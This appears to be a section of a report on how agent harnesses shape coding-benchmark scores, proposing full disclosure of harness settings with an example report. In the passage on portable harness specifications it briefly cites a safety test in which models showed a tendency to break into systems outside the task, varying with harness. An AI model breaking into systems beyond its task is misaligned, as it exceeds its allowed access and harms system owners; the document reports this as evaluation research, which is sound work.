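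*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested how well models fine-tuned for SWE-agent write missing methods. They beat the original model when both worked inside SWE-agent, but not when both answered without a harness, which is a reason to doubt that the fine-tuning improves programming in general. The step limit also affected scores. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 39.6 in SWE-agent with 10 steps and 63.5 with 75, still slightly below the 66.6 it scored with no harness.

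A model's score in the harness it was trained in is a good guide for someone who plans to use it there, but a poor basis for ranking it against models trained in other harnesses. For example, SWE-Lego leads Nex-N1 by 2.1 points in OpenHands but trails it by 6.6 in Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score, and preferably several, from harnesses outside the training data.

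Some developers already report scores from several harness set-ups. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own model, gives scores from eight on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ranging from 84.1% to 90.6%. With 89 tasks and three attempts at each, chance could explain roughly 4 of those 6.5 points. Other developers train models on runs from several harnesses. For *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 generated trajectories in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and the student model learned from about 13,000 to 14,000 successful runs in each. Varied training data doesn't guarantee transfer, though, since Nex-N1 also learned from several formats and still did poorly in two of the four harnesses.

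### Publishing the harness with the score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose that every benchmark result come with a "Harness Card". It has seven parts:

| Part | What the researchers disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits |
| Tools | The list of tools, their format, and how errors reach the model |
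| Context | Window size, summarising, retrieval and memory |
| Scheduling | The loop, retries, delegation and stopping rule |
| Observability | Logs and whether others can audit a failure |
| Verification | Checks on the output before submission |
| Governance | Permissions, secrets and human approval |

One paper argues that when models are about equally good, the harness often affects long tasks more than the model does. To test this, the researchers ran three models in three harnesses of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points.

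That result depends heavily on the experiment's design. It compared models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, using two purpose-built harnesses, one with no error recovery and one with retries, self-checks and rollback. On the molecular simulations, with a wider range of models and three finished products, the choice of model mattered far more. The totals from the two runs also never differed by more than one task, whereas a 13% flip rate would typically produce a difference of about three. The harness should still be disclosed even if the model matters more, because the harness sometimes changes which model comes first.

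To detect this, Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two models in each of two harnesses, with everything else the same. The researcher can then compare the gap between the models in the two harnesses:

```
interaction = (A − B in harness 1) − (A − B in harness 2)
```

In the molecular simulations, Opus 4.8 led GPT 5.5 by 12.5 points in OpenHands and by 2.0 in Claude Code. The difference between these leads, called the interaction, is 10.5 points. If the interaction is near zero, the gap between the models probably depends little on which of these harnesses is used.

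*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) extends the proposal to settings that change during a run, which OpenHands needs because of its condenser and model-switching tool. The paper also cites a preliminary OpenAI result from a safety test, in which a measured tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold when researchers replaced their research harness with the production harness and system prompt.

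Current practice falls well short of these proposals. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave agent benchmarks an average disclosure score of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for classical benchmarks. The audit found omissions but no false statements, and cost was among the less well-disclosed areas. It recommends that evaluation software produce the disclosures automatically, which seems more likely to work than asking authors to remember every setting.

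### What a common runner settles

A common runner is software that runs different harnesses on the same tasks in the same way. Liu and Han used one called Harbor, which started a container for each attempt and scored the result with the benchmark's own tests. This removes many accidental differences between adapters.

Researchers still have to choose the settings, and teams choose differently. Liu and Han ran their agents offline, while the Marathoner team used Harbor with the network on. Liu and Han also excluded attempts lost to infrastructure faults from the total, though another team might count them as failures. Some conditions are hard to equalise. Time limits and the handling of cut-off replies differed between Liu and Han's three harnesses, so they listed each difference and checked whether it mattered.

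Connecting a new harness can still fail in misleading ways. When Thangarajah and colleagues tried to run Codex with another company's model, their translation software logged every call as successful, but Codex froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no patches. They excluded it, whereas an automatic leaderboard might have scored it zero.

### Objections

The most practical objection is that extra runs can be expensive, though recording the settings costs almost nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1,800 attempts across nine combinations cost $215.79, or about 12 cents each. Running two models in two harnesses, twice each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, would take 4,000 attempts. That would cost $480 at 12 cents each, but $12,000 at the $3 per task that OpenHands cost in 2024. A small lab could reasonably publish its full settings and one rerun, and leave running every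 combination to better-funded groups.

Closed products are harder to disclose. Outsiders can't publish Claude Code's source, and its developers have commercial reasons to keep parts of it private. Researchers can still record the version and the messages that pass between the harness and the model, as Thangarajah and colleagues did. They also had to set the model explicitly, because Claude Code may otherwise send simple subtasks to a cheaper one. Even careful studies can't always use a single version throughout. Liu and Han used Claude Code releases from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280 during their experiments.

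Others would test each model in its best harness, since that is how people should use it. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is a sensible way to choose a product, since a buyer may not care whether the model or the harness produced the score, but reply that a ranking of models needs to separate the two. Picking the best harness can also inflate scores. If three harnesses are equally good and a researcher reports the highest of three single scores, chance adds about 1 point on 500 tasks and 3 points on 50. Tuning a harness on the test tasks is riskier still. Claw-SWE-Bench reports that automatic tuning raised one harness from 38.5% to 45.1% with Qwen 3.6-flash, but warns against treating this as a fair comparison because the tuning used the same tasks as the final test. The remedy is to choose the harness on separate tasks and then report the choice.

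### A complete report for one OpenHands result

The example below describes an imaginary Model X. The SDK version, sampling settings, turn limit and three attempts per task come from *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which used them on SWE-bench Verified. The other details, including all the results, are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks |
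| Harness | OpenHands Software Agent SDK 1.17.0, default agent; system prompt and task instruction published |
| Model | Model X, release of 1 September 2026, used for every call, including summaries |
| Model settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, high reasoning effort, 256,000-token window, replies of up to 32,000 tokens |
| Training | Fine-tuned on trajectories from OpenHands and one other harness; no tasks from SWE-bench repositories |
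| Tools | Terminal, file editor, task tracker, think and finish; no browser, MCP tools, sub-agents or model switching |
| Context | Default condenser, which summarises after 120 events |
| Sandbox and network | New Docker container for each attempt; agent can reach only the model; later Git commits removed; scoring container online |
| Budget | 200 turns, counted as model calls, and two hours per attempt; no token limit |
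| Stopping rule | Finish action, budget limit or stuck detector with default thresholds; plain messages receive a fixed reply to continue; no approval needed for commands |
| Adapter | OpenHands benchmark code at a stated commit; patch exported from Git however the run ends |
| Attempts | Three per task, each scored separately; no critic and no best-of-three selection |
| Reruns | 61.2%, 62.4% and 60.8%; mean 61.5%; average flip rate 12% |
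| Endings | 1,407 finish actions, 72 budget limits, 21 stuck detections |
| Infrastructure faults | Six attempts lost to provider outages and restarted from the beginning |
| Cost | $0.76 per attempt and $1,140 in total at list prices; 1.9 million input tokens per attempt, 94% cached, and 17,000 output tokens |
| Another harness | mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 with the same budget and network rules: 58.9%, mean of three runs |
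| Records | All 1,500 trajectories, patches and test logs published |

An abstract has no room for this table, but it can state the conditions most likely to change the score: "Model X resolved 61.5% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands SDK 1.17.0 (offline, 200 turns, one submission per attempt, mean of three runs)."
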